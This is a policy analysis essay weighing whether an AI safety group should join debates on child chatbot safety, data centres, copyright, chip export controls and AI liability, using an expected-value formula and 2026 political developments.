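A group choosing between debates can treat almost any political problem as a risk factor if it allows a long enough chain of causes. But if a chain has four steps and each has a one-in-three chance of being right, the whole chain has only about a one-in-eighty chance. The group should therefore prefer issues that are one or two steps from a catastrophe.

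Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, offered a better way to describe such issues than the old split between near-term and long-term. They found that people used the two labels for four different things, each of which is a matter of degree. Applied to two debates from 2026, their scales look roughly like this:

| Scale | Chatbots and children | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|
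| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI in question? | Today's systems | Today's systems and much stronger ones |
| Impacts: how far ahead are the effects? | Immediate | Mostly years ahead |
| Certainty: how well do people understand them? | Fairly well | Poorly |
| Extremity: how large could they be? | Terrible for some families | Possibly catastrophic for everyone |

The scales help to avoid pointless arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superintelligence by pointing out that most experts did not expect it soon, although Bostrom's argument had not assumed that they were wrong. The scales also draw attention to issues that the old labels hid, such as lasting damage from existing systems. A group that dismissed everything "near-term" might overlook surveillance, for example.

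### A formula for comparing debates

A simple formula can combine these considerations:

**value of joining = D + p × a × S − C**

- *D* is the direct effect of the work on existential risk.
- *p* is the chance that a decisive moment comes later and that the gains from this work transfer to it.
- *a* is the added chance of swaying the decision at that moment.
- *S* is the stakes, meaning how much better a good decision would be than a bad one.
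- *C* is the cost. It includes the opportunity cost (what the same time, money or credibility would have achieved elsewhere) and any damage from looking unfocused or partisan.

*D*, *S* and *C* need a common unit. Suppose that *S* is 100, and that a group is considering a chatbot bill with no direct effect on existential risk, so *D* is 0. The work would raise the group's chance of swaying the later decision by two percentage points (*a* = 0.02), at a cost of 0.4. The result then depends on *p*:

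| Assumption | p | p × a × S | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gains may well transfer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The same, but powerful AI may come sooner | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The gains probably won't transfer | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

In the second row, *p* is half as large because the decisive moment may come before the group has had time to earn anyone's trust. Joining is then barely worthwhile, since it breaks even when *p* is 0.2. *p* combines the chance that a decisive moment occurs with the chance that the gains transfer to it. Even if a decisive moment is 80% likely, the gains need at least a 25% chance of transferring for the group to break even.

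Shorter timelines may also raise *C*. A month away from frontier AI is a bigger loss if Congress is likely to settle the main questions next year than if it has ten years. Raising *C* from 0.4 to 0.6 in the second row would change the value of joining from 0.1 to −0.1.

### The inputs that are nearly unknowable

People disagree enormously about *S*, but the group can compare its options without agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be, as long as *D* is zero and the group gives up only frontier AI work. The value of that work depends on the same stakes. In the example, the group gives up a 0.4-point increase in the chance of a good decision. The chatbot work adds one point if *p* is 0.5 and 0.2 points if *p* is 0.1.

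Estimating *a* is much harder. Experiments on lobbying have measured whether legislators support a bill after a briefing, but nobody has measured whether help on one subject changes a decision on another years later. Two percentage points may be far too high for a small group. If the true figure is 0.2 points, the value in the first row of the table falls from 0.6 to −0.3. *a* can be negative if the group helps to write a law that fails publicly and officials remember it.

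*p* is nearly as uncertain, partly because nobody knows who will write the main frontier AI bill in 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, noted that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. A group could spend a year helping one committee's staff, only for the bill to go to another committee.

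A group knows what it pays its staff, but the rest of *C* changes with the political calendar. In mid-September 2026, senators expected none of their AI safety proposals to move, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. One more lobbyist on frontier AI would probably have achieved little then, so a group gave up little by working on another bill. It will give up more in January, when Democrats take over with 56 of the 100 senators and a large House majority.

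The formula's inputs are too poor for its numerical output to be reliable. It is more useful for identifying which assumption a decision depends on. For example, two colleagues who disagree about joining a copyright debate may find that they disagree only about whether musicians will still be allies in three years.

### Chatbots and children

People can care about the debate over AI and children without a theory of existential risk. *On AI and Children* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that language models' first harms to society were teenage suicides, not the bioattacks that safety researchers had worried about. Ambrose cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice.

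For a safety group, the best reason to join the child-safety debate is that it is producing institutions that check AI companies. In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo outside child-safety audits. Lau and colleagues report that the state also passed a law to register AI auditors. Somebody will now have to decide how independent an auditor must be, what it may inspect and what happens when a company fails. Officials could reuse good answers for frontier AI. The cause is also popular. In polling cited by Transformer, 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology industry.

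The case against joining is that most of the bills are narrow. Leicht's *AI & Child Safety* argued that age checks have failed on every platform that had to adopt them, because children lie about their age or move to worse sites. The checks do help companies shift the blame, since a company that has one can say that the child or the parents got around it. Leicht thought a narrow fix would use up political momentum that could have produced broader rules on persuasive AI. *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, written by a campaigner, likewise warned that a legislature that has passed a weak law may not pass another for years.

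Joining a debate also makes enemies. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, so the law affects adults either way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes a federal chatbot bill because it would impose the same rules on every family (Mullin 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). Others doubt safety groups' motives. *The AI Safety Racket*, a hostile article in Dossier, says Encode gave $10,000 to a Republican legislator in Utah five days before he introduced a bill on AI transparency and child safety, and presents this as an attempt to smuggle AI regulation into conservative states. Donating to a sympathetic legislator is ordinary politics, but the charge could make other Republicans wary.

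Nearly 100 state bills are already in circulation, so one more helper on a typical bill adds little. A safety group would probably do better to skip the fights over age checks and help write the rules for auditors, where technical knowledge like its own is scarce and few other groups are competing for attention.

### Data-centre moratoriums

Training and running AI models takes huge data centres, and many people who live near them object to the noise, the water use and the effect on electricity bills. These grievances are real whether or not AI is dangerous. In 2026 about 86% of voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, supported banning data centres.

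A safety group might join the debate over data centres because it is the one AI issue on which large numbers of ordinary voters have already organised. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. A wide enough moratorium could also slow AI development directly. According to Inside AI Policy, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez planned a bill to ban AI data centres until the country has safeguards against a wide range of harms. This would go beyond complaints about land use and place a condition on the whole industry.

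A local ban is unlikely to have that effect, because a company can build in the next county or another country. Computing power that moves abroad might be harder for an American regulator to monitor, so *D* could even be negative. The neighbours' demands also differ from the safety group's, and politicians can satisfy them separately. In September, California passed seven laws on data centres' energy and water use. Late that month, the only AI measure Congress still might pass before the elections was a weak bill on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

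A safety group that campaigns for moratoriums would also make it easier for President Trump to treat worries about data centres and AI risk as a single left-wing cause. In September he blamed the "Radical Left" for both.

The access is also mostly to the wrong people, since city councils and utility regulators don't write frontier AI laws. But governors do sign them, and many of the candidates who won state offices in November had promised to deal with data centres. A group could reasonably advise a new governor on data centres without joining a campaign for a ban. At the federal level, the AI Now Institute warns that the White House wants to override state and local authority to speed up construction. This matters to both safety groups and neighbours, who can oppose it together, much as groups with other concerns opposed preemption in 2025.

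### Copyright

Writers, musicians and newspapers want AI companies to pay for the work they train on. Whether people can still earn a living from creative work matters, but it has little to do with extinction. A rule that made companies disclose their training data might help regulators a little, by letting them see whether a model had learned from dangerous material.

A safety group would benefit mainly from keeping musicians, who have friends in both parties, as allies against preemption. There is also some overlap with child safety, because Ambrose wants copyright owners to be able to stop chatbots from misusing characters that children trust.

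However, much of the copyright dispute is in the courts, where a group can't win goodwill from legislators. The Justice Department has backed OpenAI in its court case with the *New York Times*, so a group that sides with publishers would also be opposing the administration on an issue the group didn't need to take up.

Taking sides could also drive away lawmakers. Leicht's *The Flood* describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation attacked the preemption clause in Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June draft. The group ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass. He worries that the next lawmaker who cares deeply about frontier safety, but disagrees with safety groups' usual allies about copyright or privacy, may decide that it is safer to propose nothing.

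Of the five debates, copyright has the weakest case for joining. *D* is close to zero, joining would help in later debates mainly by building goodwill with musicians, and a public position could lose the group a vote it needs. A group that wants musicians' help against preemption can ask for it without taking a position on copyright.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. This debate is barely peripheral to existential risk, because the chips help determine who can train frontier models and how soon. It also matters for ordinary military reasons. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to licensing records in Lau and colleagues. The buyers included two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

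The controls became a subject of active debate in November, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Members of both parties pressed for stricter controls in the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on advanced AI chips on 16 November.

Work on chips could also transfer unusually well. Any agreement to limit frontier AI would need inspectors who know where the chips are, and people who have learned to track chips for export control could help those inspectors. Their contacts might also be useful, since the Commerce Department runs the export controls and would house the regulator in the main December bills, although a different office might do the work.

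The best reason to stay out comes from the risk-factor argument. If tension between states feeds into most sources of existential risk, a policy meant to hold back a rival could do harm even if it works as intended. Chinese officials may be less willing to agree on limits with a country that is trying to cut off their chip supply, and American companies may treat the resulting lead as a reason to race. Nobody knows whether slowing Chinese developers reduces risk by more than the added rivalry increases it, so even the sign of *D* is uncertain. According to Inside AI Policy, a bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would instead bar exports of advanced chips to any country without rules on existential risks from AI. Other governments could then get the chips by adopting such rules, though the condition would be more persuasive if the United States had them itself.

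A safety group without expertise in hardware or China would add little to a debate full of defence specialists and chip companies. A group with that expertise should probably join, but focus on tracking chips and on conditions that another country could meet, rather than on beating China.

### Liability

Liability law determines who pays when an AI system causes harm. Families whose children have died after using chatbots have a stake in it, as would a company whose servers an AI agent damaged.

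Liability appeals to safety advocates because a duty to take reasonable care, like the broad wording of consumer law, can cover both a chatbot and a frontier model. The debate also involves some people who matter to safety policy. Josh Hawley, a sponsor of the federal evaluation bill, has worked with Democrats on legislation to allow product-liability suits over AI, according to Point of View, a commentary site. States may also ask for more than money. Florida, for example, sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

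But liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $3 billion on a precaution that eliminated the danger, although everyone else would gain from it. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or collect damages.

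Some people who care about children also criticize a broad duty of care. Ambrose objects that "duty of care" is so vague that it would lead to expensive lawsuits, and that companies would respond by hiding useful material on suicide or eating disorders. Business groups have fought over liability for decades, so a small safety group could spend a lot of time on the issue without being noticed.

Even so, liability is probably the best of the five for a group that knows some law. A liability law can be worded to cover frontier AI directly, and a precaution that prevents small accidents will sometimes prevent large ones. The group should also ask for measures that work before harm occurs. Compulsory insurance, for example, would give insurers a reason to inspect a model before agreeing to cover it. Insurance could help with disasters that people survive, but only rules that stop a dangerous model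 in time are useful against extinction.
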